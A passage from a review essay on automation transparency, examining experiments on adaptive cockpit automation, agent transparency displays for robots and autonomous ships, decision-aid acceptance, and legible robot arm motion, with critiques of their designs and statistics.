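The accident can't show whether a more informative display would have helped, because nobody flew the same approach with one. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied a related question at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. The automation could take over a task when it estimated that the pilot's workload was too high, and hand it back when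 workload was low.

Each pilot completed four ten-minute blocks. In two of them, a "transparent" panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act, and let the pilot adjust to some extent how the automation made decisions. In the other two, an "opaque" display had only the switches for each task. The automation either suggested a change and left the decision to the pilot (voluntary) or made the change itself (forced). The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked questions using SAGAT. The mean scores below include the pilots' own ratings of how well they understood the system. The table removes the minus sign from the published multitasking efficiency figures so that a higher number means better performance.

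| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 5.16 | 5.10 | 4.96 | 5.05 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation. Their figures support only the claim about comprehension. Self-rated workload hardly changed. Transparency had a statistically significant effect on two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and performance on the warning lights, and pilots did better on both with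 the transparent display. The researchers had reversed the signs of these two scores so that higher would mean more workload, and seem to have overlooked this when interpreting the results.

The projection result is harder to interpret. If higher scores always meant better awareness, as the researchers say, pilots did much better with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 against 0.29. But the researchers also say they scored numerical answers by percentage deviation from the true value. If they did not convert those deviations, a higher score would mean a worse answer, and their conclusion about projection would be right after all.

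Even with the scoring settled, the result might reveal little about whether pilots could foresee the automation's behaviour. The only projection question Vogl and colleagues quote is "How many seconds until the next subjective workload prompt?" Pilots rated their workload at these prompts, which came every 30 seconds whatever the automation was doing. A pilot could answer perfectly by counting and still not know which task the automation was about to take away. The researchers could have tested pilots' foresight directly by freezing the forced blocks shortly before a change and asking which task would change hands next, and how sure the pilot was.

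## Robot and ship displays that state plans, reasons and forecasts

The crew of flight 214 could see which mode the autothrottle was in but had to work out what it would do. Designers of displays for military robots and autonomous ships have tried to fill this gap by showing the machine's plan, the reasons for it, and a forecast of what will happen. Disclosure should be most likely to improve foresight here, because the forecast is on the screen. In experiments, people often make better decisions with these displays and sometimes have better situation awareness, but several of the experiments did not have participants predict what the machine would do.

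### Three levels of disclosure

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model that many of these designers follow. It sorts what a machine can disclose into three levels:

- Level 1 is the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasons for those actions and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is the outcomes it projects, how likely they are and how uncertain it is about them.

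For example, a robot carrying supplies to a squad might display at level 1 that it is heading for the bridge with 60% of its battery left. Level 2 adds that it chose the bridge because the ford is flooded. Level 3 adds that it should arrive in twenty minutes with 35% of its battery left, but that the bridge may be closed.

The three levels of transparency come from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, whose stages are perceiving, understanding and projecting. Endsley's stages describe what is in a person's mind, and each depends on the one before, because people can't understand what they haven't noticed. The transparency levels don't have to build on each other, because they describe what a display shows. An operator in a hurry may need only the machine's proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3), not the reasons (level 2).

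The matching level numbers can be misleading, though. Projection in Endsley's sense includes foreseeing the machine's next action, but the model puts proposed actions at level 1 and their expected outcomes at level 3. An operator who wants to know where the robot will go next can find that at level 1. If the bridge turns out to be closed and the robot has not yet displayed a new plan, neither level helps much. The operator then has to predict what the robot will do from how it chooses routes, and only level 2 gives any clue to that.

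### The Autonomous Squad Member

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model with a simulated ground robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Forty-five students watched an icon of the robot follow a fixed route across a map and answered questions about it, but could not steer it or give it orders. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 15, each with a different display.

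Group 1 saw icons for four of the robot's resources (perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications), coloured green, yellow or red. Group 2 also saw zones on the map that could help or hinder the robot. For example, a red terrain zone marked ground that might be hard to cross, and a green one marked an easy passage. Other zones marked shelling and radio conditions. Group 3 saw all of this plus two kinds of level 3 information. Zones were drawn faint if uncertain and solid if certain, and a second set of icons showed the robot's forecast of the resources it would have left at the end of the route.

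After about 45 minutes of training, everyone watched the same six scenarios in the same order. Each of eight questions came up three times per scenario. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Group 1 (status) | Group 2 (plus reasons) | Group 3 (plus forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which resources are green now? | 92.4 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| 2. Which resources fell most recently? | 79.3 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
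| 3. Which resource need the robot worry about least? | 81.7 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| 4. How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 63.3 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| 5. When did the status icon last change? | 59.5 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| 6. How many hazard zones are visible? | 60.8 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| 7. What type of hazard did the robot last cross? | 37.1 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| 8. Why did the resources fall? | 30.8 | 85.5 | 79.2 |

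Group 1 did much worse on the last three questions, but its display had no hazard zones, so the right answer would have been "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair, so they left those questions out when comparing all three groups. They also left out question 4 for statistical reasons. On the remaining four questions, the groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%, so the group with the most information did slightly worst, contrary to what the model suggests. The pattern of scores across the four questions differed significantly between groups (p = 0.014), but the researchers found no significant differences when they tested each question separately.

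Boyce and colleagues then compared the two richer displays on six of the questions and found almost no difference (p = 0.978). If the displays were equally good, differences at least that large would turn up about 98% of the time. But the groups were so small that this is weak evidence that forecasts make no difference. On question 3, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding forecasts runs from about 18 points worse to 15 points better. Boyce and colleagues suggest treating the experiment as a pilot.

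The abstract is harder to defend. It reports that the questions revealed no significant differences between the groups, even though the body gives a result with p = 0.014. It then concludes that the research demonstrates the potential of such displays to improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. In the body, Boyce and colleagues also claim partial support for their hypothesis that awareness increases with each level, though their averages show no such increase. The evidence on trust is also weak. On one questionnaire, trust rose from about 57 to 61 points in group 2 and fell slightly in the other two groups. A second questionnaire, about trust in robots, showed no comparable effect.

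More importantly for foresight, none of the eight questions were about what the robot would do. Most were about the present display or the recent past, and question 8 was about a cause. Question 3 comes closest, because judging which resource is safest involves some thought about the future, and scores on it fell slightly as the displays became richer. So none of the questions required a forecast, even though that was the distinctive feature of the display the researchers built.

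When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people in group 3 named the icons for current status, and nobody named the predicted ones. Only 3 people in group 3 named the zones, compared with 11 in group 2. The researchers suggest making the two kinds of icon less alike. That may help, but people may also have ignored the forecast because they had no use for it.

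Asking "Which resource will be red at the end of the route?" would have helped somewhat, but group 3 could have answered it with the screen hidden by remembering an icon. A better question would ask about something the display had not shown, such as what would happen to the battery if the robot went through the red terrain zone instead of round it.

Participants rated the robot's predictability in one item of the 14-item questionnaire about trust in robots. They never predicted what the robot would do, so the experiment cannot show whether their ratings matched how well they could anticipate it.

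### Seventeen experiments on richer displays

One small experiment can easily miss a benefit, so the other experiments matter too. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparent displays in safety-critical work that met its selection criteria. About half concerned the military, and eight used the three-level model. The review covers only peer-reviewed publications, so it leaves out technical reports like the one by Boyce and colleagues.

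Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and only some found an improvement. In one, people watching a robot squad member cross an urban area understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next when the display gave them more information, the result Boyce and colleagues had sought. Other experiments with a robot squad member found no gain. Awareness improved when displays showed a drone's past, present or planned flight path, and when operators could exchange messages with the drone in ordinary language.

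In another experiment, people supervised a robot navigating a course. One version of the robot gave reasons for its actions, such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." A second version added that it was turning to avoid a collision. This addition counts as level 3 because it states a projected outcome, but it made no difference to awareness. This is unsurprising, since most people can guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle. Whether a forecast helps depends on what the person could already have predicted, which the model's levels do not take into account.

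In all 17 experiments, the researchers compared displays with less information to displays with more. Nobody seems to have tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that plans and outcomes might be enough without reasons. When a display with all three levels does better, it is therefore hard to know whether the forecasts caused the improvement.

The most discouraging result comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments with licensed control room operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and displays showed its activity next to each component. Operators responded faster to upsets and detected more of them. In the third, the automation handled the start-up of the whole plant, and extra screens showed what it had done and was doing. The operators'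 awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant.

An AI agent with its own job is more like the automation in the third experiment. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that what works for components will work for agents. Their experiments cannot establish why transparency failed in the third experiment, because two things changed at once. An agent's behaviour may be harder to convey, or the problem may have been that operators had to look away from the plant to read the new screens.

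Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency shows promise for situation awareness and performance when people respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it. Their discussion is more cautious about awareness when people respond to proposals, because only one such experiment measured it. That experiment found a gain on a SAGAT-type test but none on a self-rating. The results were unclear when people only monitored the machine. The reviewers could not combine the results statistically because some researchers had reported too little about them. Twelve of the experiments also used people with no expertise in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176.

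A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a later paper on how people comply with automation. Transparency also improved their situation awareness and made them depend more on the automation. Because the meta-analysis combined results from several studies, these benefits are unlikely to be accidents of small samples.

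### Ships that avoid collisions by themselves

Supervising an autonomous ship requires foresight, because the supervisor may have to decide early whether to step in. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, describe operators who would monitor ships remotely and take over when necessary. They need to know whether the ship has detected a ferry, which way it plans to turn, and whether the turn will bring it too close to another vessel.

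Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, began with observations and interviews of 11 navigators to establish what they need to know when avoiding collisions. Five navigators then helped develop displays that showed the system's reasoning in layers. In the final experiment, 34 navigators supervised autonomous collision avoidance in realistic traffic situations. The display's transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload.

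This is better evidence than the squad member experiment in some ways, because the participants knew the job and the designers had first found out what it required. But it is less direct evidence about whether operators can anticipate what the system will do. Projection at sea includes where other ships are going as well as what one's own ship will do, so an operator may understand the traffic better and still be surprised when the autonomous ship turns to port. Researchers could separate the two by asking operators about the supervised ship alone, just before a manoeuvre.

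Madsen and colleagues tried a similar approach with nautical students and licensed navigators in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. Their displays used labels, diagrams and simulations to explain what the system was doing. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but situation awareness did not improve uniformly, and decision-making became somewhat more passive. People may like a forecast because it spares them from making their own, which could leave a navigator less ready when the forecast is wrong.

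### Accepting and rejecting advice

The strongest results come from a different kind of task, in which a program recommends how to use a set of unmanned vehicles and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. Chen and colleagues judge a transparent display by whether operators accept accurate suggestions and override inaccurate ones, so this task suits their approach. They don't expect transparency to raise trust in general, since an operator who can see that a machine is unreliable ought to trust it less.

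Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people defend a base with land, air and sea vehicles while a software agent proposed plans. When the agent was more transparent, participants accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones. Stowers and colleagues (2020) found much the same in a similar experiment. Participants did not report a higher workload in either study. The model is meant to improve decisions without adding workload, but researchers have had difficulty achieving both in later experiments.

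*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on complacency, the tendency to go along with a machine without checking it. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, and an agent called RoboLeader sometimes suggested a new route. In the first experiment, participants had information only about the current route. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but when they also received a piece of information that created ambiguity, they became more complacent, chose worse routes and were worse at judging when to trust the agent. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing disclosures. It may also make the agent's reasons redundant,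 because people who can compare the routes themselves have less need to know why the agent prefers one.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments with a simpler task. For each mission, a student chooses between two vehicles according to how soon they will arrive, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they will use. The importance of each consideration varies from mission to mission, and factors such as rain or traffic along the route change the figures. A program does the calculations and recommends a vehicle. It sometimes misses one of these factors or miscalculates its effect, so a student who checks the calculations can catch the mistake.

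In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions with a program that advised them which vehicle to use and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed only how important the program rated each consideration. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the program rated higher on each, which factors it had included and how they changed the scores. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the good advice, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the program more. They did not reject more of the bad advice.

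An invented example shows how this can raise performance. Suppose the program gives good advice on 75 of 100 missions, and a student accepts 60 of the good recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 bad ones, making 75 correct decisions. If a fuller display leads the student to accept 68 of the good recommendations and still reject 15 of the bad ones, the total rises to 83. The student has become better at telling good advice from bad, because someone who was only more willing to agree would also have accepted more bad advice. But the whole gain comes from agreeing with the program, and the student still accepts the same 10 harmful recommendations.

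Other experiments differ on this point. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, from the same laboratory, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found that transparency helped students reject bad advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, perhaps because they saw less reason to check. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

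Two attempts to make people check more carefully had little success. Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the program was "highly" confident in its advice (right about 90% of the time) or only "somewhat" confident (about 60%). When the program was less confident, these students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and overall they did no better than students who weren't shown its confidence. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), when students trusted the system too much or too little, it told them to take their time and check the display. The fuller display helped them, but the warnings had no further benefit.

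In all of these experiments, students saw an explanation together with a recommendation, so it was unclear how much each contributed. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Their 142 students saw no extra information, a medium amount (the program's final scores for each vehicle) or a large amount (the scores and how the program had calculated them). Everyone did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

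Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89%. When students had recommendations, those who also had extra information chose correctly on 91% of missions, significantly more often than those without it. Without recommendations, students with extra information scored 86%, no better than the others. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information improved performance only when a recommendation accompanied it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because although the gain was significant only with recommendations, it was not significantly larger than the gain without them (interaction p = 0.28).

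After each mission, students also judged whether the program's information had been accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference is statistically significant and fits the idea that people check less when they have already been given an answer, but one percentage point is a weak basis for design decisions.

### Why better use of advice isn't better foresight

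As in Alufaisan and Marusich's study, people in these experiments see the recommendation before they decide and only have to judge whether it is right. That skill is useful, but someone can have it without being able to predict what the program will recommend.

A student could appear to judge the program's advice well while knowing nothing about how the program behaves. During training in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, students working alone chose the right vehicle 86% of the time, while the program's recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions. A student who ignored the program, kept up that 86% accuracy and made mistakes unrelated to the program's would accept about 86% of its good advice and reject about 86% of its bad advice.

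At the other extreme, a student who accepts every recommendation will accept all the good ones, and a persuasive explanation can move people toward accepting everything. In the 2024 experiment, trust rose with the fuller display, although the program's reliability did not change. The students may have trusted the program too little before, which would make the change an improvement, but we cannot tell from the trust ratings or the number of good recommendations accepted.

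The two skills overlap. A student who has noticed that the program often misses rain can predict some of its bad recommendations and will reject them more quickly. Getting better at rejecting bad advice would therefore suggest foresight more strongly than getting better at accepting good advice, but the Western Australian experiments mostly found improvement only in accepting good advice. Improvement in rejecting bad advice would still not be conclusive, because a student can also catch a mistake by redoing the sum.

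A small change to the task would let it test foresight. After a block of missions with one of the displays, the researchers could show new missions without any recommendation and ask students to predict which vehicle the program will choose. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, they would need to include enough missions that the program gets wrong. Students could also give their confidence in each prediction. At present, they learn after every mission whether they and the program were right, which helps them judge both, but operators in the field may not get this feedback.

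### Do richer displays overload people?

Chen and colleagues expected more transparency to increase the operator's workload by adding more to read. They thought good design could limit the increase, partly because a machine that calculates likely outcomes saves the operator from working them out. If the extra reading outweighed any benefit, that would be a serious objection to such displays.

The workload results mostly go against the objection. The three groups in the squad member experiment reported average workloads of 38, 37 and 41 on a scale from 0 to 100, which did not differ significantly. The ship navigators' workload did not change either. Of the experiments van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, several found a decrease in workload and only two found an increase. In one of those two, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, the increase was mainly in ratings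 of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read.

How much work a display leaves for the reader seems to matter more than how much information it gives. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, students took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision without extra information, 19.9 seconds with a medium amount and 15.7 seconds with a large amount. Workload ratings followed the same pattern (51, 59 and 53). To check a final score, students have to reconstruct the sum unless they can see the working. According to the abstract, increased information led to faster decisions and lower workload, but that is true only of the large amount compared with the medium, since students were quickest and reported the lowest workload with no extra information.

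However, low workload can mean that people are ignoring the additional information, as most of group 3 seem to have done with the squad member's forecasts. Some people may also struggle even when the average result is good. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), another Western Australian experiment with the vehicle task, transparency improved decisions only for students who were better at controlling their attention.

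People may also fail to notice when a display makes them perform worse. The nuclear operators in Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment reported no extra workload from the new screens, even though they missed more of the plant's problems.

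## Robot arms that move so that people can guess the goal

The displays in those experiments gave people something extra to read. A robot arm can also reveal its goal through its movement, which someone working beside it may be watching anyway. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa worked out in 2013 how a robot could calculate such motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the full method and tested it further. The person has to predict the arm's goal, usually the object it will pick up, from its movement so far.

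### Two formulas for two predictions

Dragan and Srinivasa call a robot arm's motion predictable, in a narrower sense than usual, if it matches what someone who knows which object the arm is reaching for would expect. They call it legible if someone who has seen only the early part of the motion can infer the object.

Both formulas rest on a finding from psychology that people expect others, including robots, to reach their goals efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa represent this expectation as a cost:

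predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the arm's whole movement from start to goal, and C[ξ] is its cost, meaning whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low. The function exp(−C) gives a score of 1 when the cost is 0, and the score falls toward 0 as the cost rises. In the main example, the cost is half the squared speed, added up over the movement. A straight line at constant speed has the lowest cost, so it is the most predictable movement.

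Legibility takes two steps. The first is to work out, for each possible goal G, how much effort the arm has wasted if G is where it is going:

excess(G) = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(−excess(G)) ÷ Z

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the arm moved, and P(G | path so far) is how likely they think it is now. Dividing by Z, the sum of P(G) × exp(−excess(G)) over all goals, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule plus an assumption that each unit of wasted cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

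The second step averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The integrals run over time t from the start of the movement to its end at T, and f(t) is the weight given to each moment. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, which gives early moments the most weight, because the goal of every movement is obvious by the end.

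### Two cups side by side

Suppose an arm is reaching for the right-hand of two cups that stand close together, and the observer initially thinks both are equally likely to be the goal. The table compares a direct reach with one that bends out to the right, both at the same moment partway through.

| Reach | Excess cost, right cup | Excess cost, left cup | exp(−excess), right | exp(−excess), left | Probability of right cup |
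|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Exaggerated arc | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The direct reach is a fully efficient way to reach the right cup, but it would also be a nearly efficient way to start towards the left cup, so the observer can do little better than guess. The arc is slightly inefficient for reaching the right cup and very inefficient for reaching the left one. The probability the observer assigns to each cup depends on the difference between the two inefficiencies, which is 0.2 for the direct reach and 1.5 for the arc.

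Suppose each reach takes four seconds and we score its legibility by averaging the probability after one, two and three seconds, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the direct reach gives 0.52, 0.55 and 0.75, its score is about 0.57. If the arc gives 0.65, 0.82 and 0.95, its score is about 0.76. But the arc is less predictable. Even if it takes the best route from now on, its total cost is 0.3 higher than the direct reach's, so its predictability score is only 74% as high (exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.74).

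Predictability and legibility conflict only when the arm's goal is ambiguous. If the cups stood at opposite ends of the table, a direct reach would be both predictable and legible. The closer together the cups are, the more the arm has to curve its path to show which one it is reaching for.

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the direct path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the legibility score. They noticed that with two goals and their usual cost, bending the path further always raises the score, however absurd the path becomes. If the excesses were 10 and 12, the formula would still give the right cup a probability of 0.88, because it allows only two goals. A real observer would probably conclude that the robot was broken or doing something else. The formula could account for this with a third possibility, "neither cup", given a fixed weight of 0.05 in place of exp(−excess).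 The right cup would still get 0.78 on the moderate arc, but "neither" would get more than 0.99 on the absurd path. Dragan and Srinivasa instead cap the cost of the path at a limit they call β, and trust the formula only below it.

The same two definitions are still in use. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates them in work on generating motion whose expressiveness can be adjusted.

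### Whether observers reason like the formula

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a character reaching for one of two objects. The character was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person whose head was out of the picture, and the reach was either direct or exaggerated. To test legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Exaggerated reaches averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, while random guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference between exaggerated and direct reaches was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The effect was weaker for the human character, perhaps because people have firm expectations about human movement and lose confidence when it looks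 even slightly odd.

Other people, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated how well each video matched it. They rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher on a 7-point scale, again a small effect. For HERB, though, people did not expect the direct reach any more than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five new people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support.

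This is a serious problem for the method, because both formulas require knowing what cost the observer has in mind. If five people expect five different movements, no single cost will suit them all. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning the model of the observer from labelled examples instead of writing it by hand. That could correct a wrong guess about what people expect on average, but a robot would still need information about the particular person in front of it.

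The second experiment tested β, the cap on how exaggerated a path can be. The researchers showed 297 people a dot moving along one of seven paths, from direct to highly exaggerated. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, but did not fall significantly even at 320. Most people who saw the most exaggerated path stopped the video either very early or near the end, so the score did not capture any confusion in between. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people half of a path. People were more confident and more often right with the path at β = 40 than with either the direct path or the most exaggerated one. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to believe the dot was going to neither goal. So the formula describes observers fairly well for moderate detours but fails for large ones.

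### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested people who, unlike those watching a video, had their own work to do while the robot moved. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders with a real robot, which fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Participants could start collecting as soon as they knew which cup the robot was going for. Each did the task with three kinds of motion: legible, direct and "functional". Functional motion comes from a standard planner that looks for any collision-free path, and it can be erratic.

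The main test was the third order, when the cups stood close together. Participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with direct motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. There was no difference when the cups were far apart, as the formula implies. Participants were by far the slowest with functional motion, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had picked the least legible of several paths the planner produced.

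Knowing the goal sooner did not clearly help people make the tea faster. Fifteen people finished faster with legible motion than with direct motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In recordings, some participants identified the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. They did not fully trust their own prediction, so they lost some of the time they had gained.

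One participant noticed that the robot fetched the cups in the same order each time, and so identified the cup almost immediately even when the robot moved erratically.

Participants' ratings were misleading about predictability. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct motion, and some described it as "direct" or "efficient", although it was neither. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, deciding that they would have expected the motion because it had made their job easier. To check, they showed videos to 16 people who did not have to guess a goal, and about 70% said that the direct motion better matched their expectations. The questionnaire had asked about the path the arm would take to a known cup, but the first group's answers seem to have reflected how easily they had guessed the cup.

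### When people already know the goal

Legible motion does not help when the person already knows the goal. People already knew it in the second and fourth tea orders, when only one cup was left in the row the robot was using, and they already know it in much repetitive factory work. But someone standing beside the arm may still need to know what path it will take.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tested whether people could learn this from examples. Twenty-five people saw HERB about to reach for a bottle and imagined how its arm would move. They then watched three videos and picked the one that matched what they had imagined, or said that none did. Before training, they picked HERB's actual movement 62% of the time. After watching 13 example reaches, they picked it 77% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, for bottle positions from the examples. It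 did not improve for new positions at the edge of the table.

The participants seem not to have realised that their predictions had not improved on the new positions. When asked whether the examples had helped them predict how HERB would move in a new situation, they answered 5.8 out of 7 on average, and they were equally confident in their ability to make such predictions.

Some motion is also harder to learn. When the researchers made HERB move unlike a human arm, using its shoulder more and its wrist less, accuracy among 24 new people rose only from 34% to 48%. Other groups that saw 21 or 29 examples did no better. When one of the alternatives was the more natural movement, people picked it slightly more often than the movement they had been studying.

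In a final experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought they safely could while it reached for an object. After watching examples of its motion, they stood about 7 inches closer, and 8 of the 16 were now too close. The increase in people standing too close was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), so it may have been due to chance. If the increase is real, a little familiarity can make people overconfident in their predictions. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer.

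### Crowded tables and distracted people

Most tests of legible motion have used two or three objects. Even with three cups, it is hard to signal a reach for the middle one. Suppose the arm reaches directly for the middle cup, with an excess cost of 0 for that cup and 0.2 for each of its neighbours. The middle cup's probability is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.82 + 0.82), or 0.38. Bending the path to either side would make the cup on that side look more likely, so the direct reach is already the most legible one available, and the observer has to wait for the goal to become clear.

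Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch real robots reach for one of five objects in a row, or one of 20 scattered over a table. After each section of a reach, people ranked their five best guesses of the target. The study compared an established legible planner with a new one, which draws the hand towards the target and pushes it away from everything else. The new planner did significantly better with 20 objects, but the two did about equally well with five.

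People's guesses were also closer to the target on the tidy table. That comparison is less informative, because the score adds up the distances of wrong guesses, and there are more ways to guess wrong on a table with 20 objects. Neither planner used Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well their method would work on a crowded table. Still, two planners can seem equally good on a tidy table and differ on a crowded one, which is a reason for caution about results from experiments with two cups.

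The formula also describes an observer who watches the whole movement. Someone measuring out tea may look up halfway through and miss the early part of the arc, which carries most of the information. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies this problem with robots that meet people in a hallway. Its title indicates that the effects depend on whether the person is distracted and on which intention the motion expresses. The researchers expected people to benefit more from seeing which side the robot would pass on than from seeing its destination. That seems plausible, since someone about to collide with a robot has little need to know its destination.

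### Showing what the robot thinks the person wants

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. Designers intend it mainly for people with motor impairments. The user knows the goal but not whether the robot has inferred it correctly. If the robot helps by the most direct route and two objects lie in nearly the same direction, its motion doesn't show which one it is heading for. The user may keep steering unnecessarily or notice a mistake late.

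Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapted legible motion to this problem. A full path is no use when the user may change direction at any moment, so they score each small movement a:

legibility(a) = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most confusable other goal)

Each P is the probability that a user heading for that goal would make movement a. A score of 0 means the movement fits both goals equally well, and a high score means it fits only the inferred goal. The robot multiplies this score by a weight, adds a score for how close the movement brings it to the inferred goal, and chooses the movement with the highest total.

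Twenty people steered an on-screen dot towards one of two neighbouring targets, with the weight on legibility set to 0 (standard), 5 (medium) or 10 (high). Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked them whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

| Measure | Standard | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
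| Correctly named the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating of intuitiveness (1–10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Rating of collaboration (1–10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With standard assistance, people did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The high scores in the other two conditions are harder to interpret, because participants knew which target they wanted and could answer correctly just by naming it whenever the robot had inferred it correctly. Liu and colleagues do not separate those trials from ones in which the robot was wrong. People could have done the same with standard assistance but evidently didn't do so much, probably because they doubted that the robot had understood them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that legible motion reassures people when the robot is right, but provides little evidence about whether they would notice when it is wrong.

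The motion was more intuitive at the high setting than at the medium setting, but the collaboration ratings did not improve. Some participants found the high setting overly assertive and preferred the medium one, even though it made the robot's goal slightly less clear.

If the robot were confident about the wrong goal, this design would make its mistake obvious but also harder to correct. The user's joystick initially has 60% of the control over the arm's movement, but that share can fall to 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its inferred goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the case of a mistaken robot. More generally, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the detailed effects of legible motion on people's corrections as largely unexplored.

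Liu and colleagues also had 15 people use a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance, they used the joystick 27% less, although each reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). For safety and continuity, the researchers did not stop the arm to ask participants what it had inferred, so they did not directly measure how well people anticipated the real robot. The drop in joystick use suggests that people recognised sooner that they could let the robot finish.

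### Naming the goal on a screen or aloud

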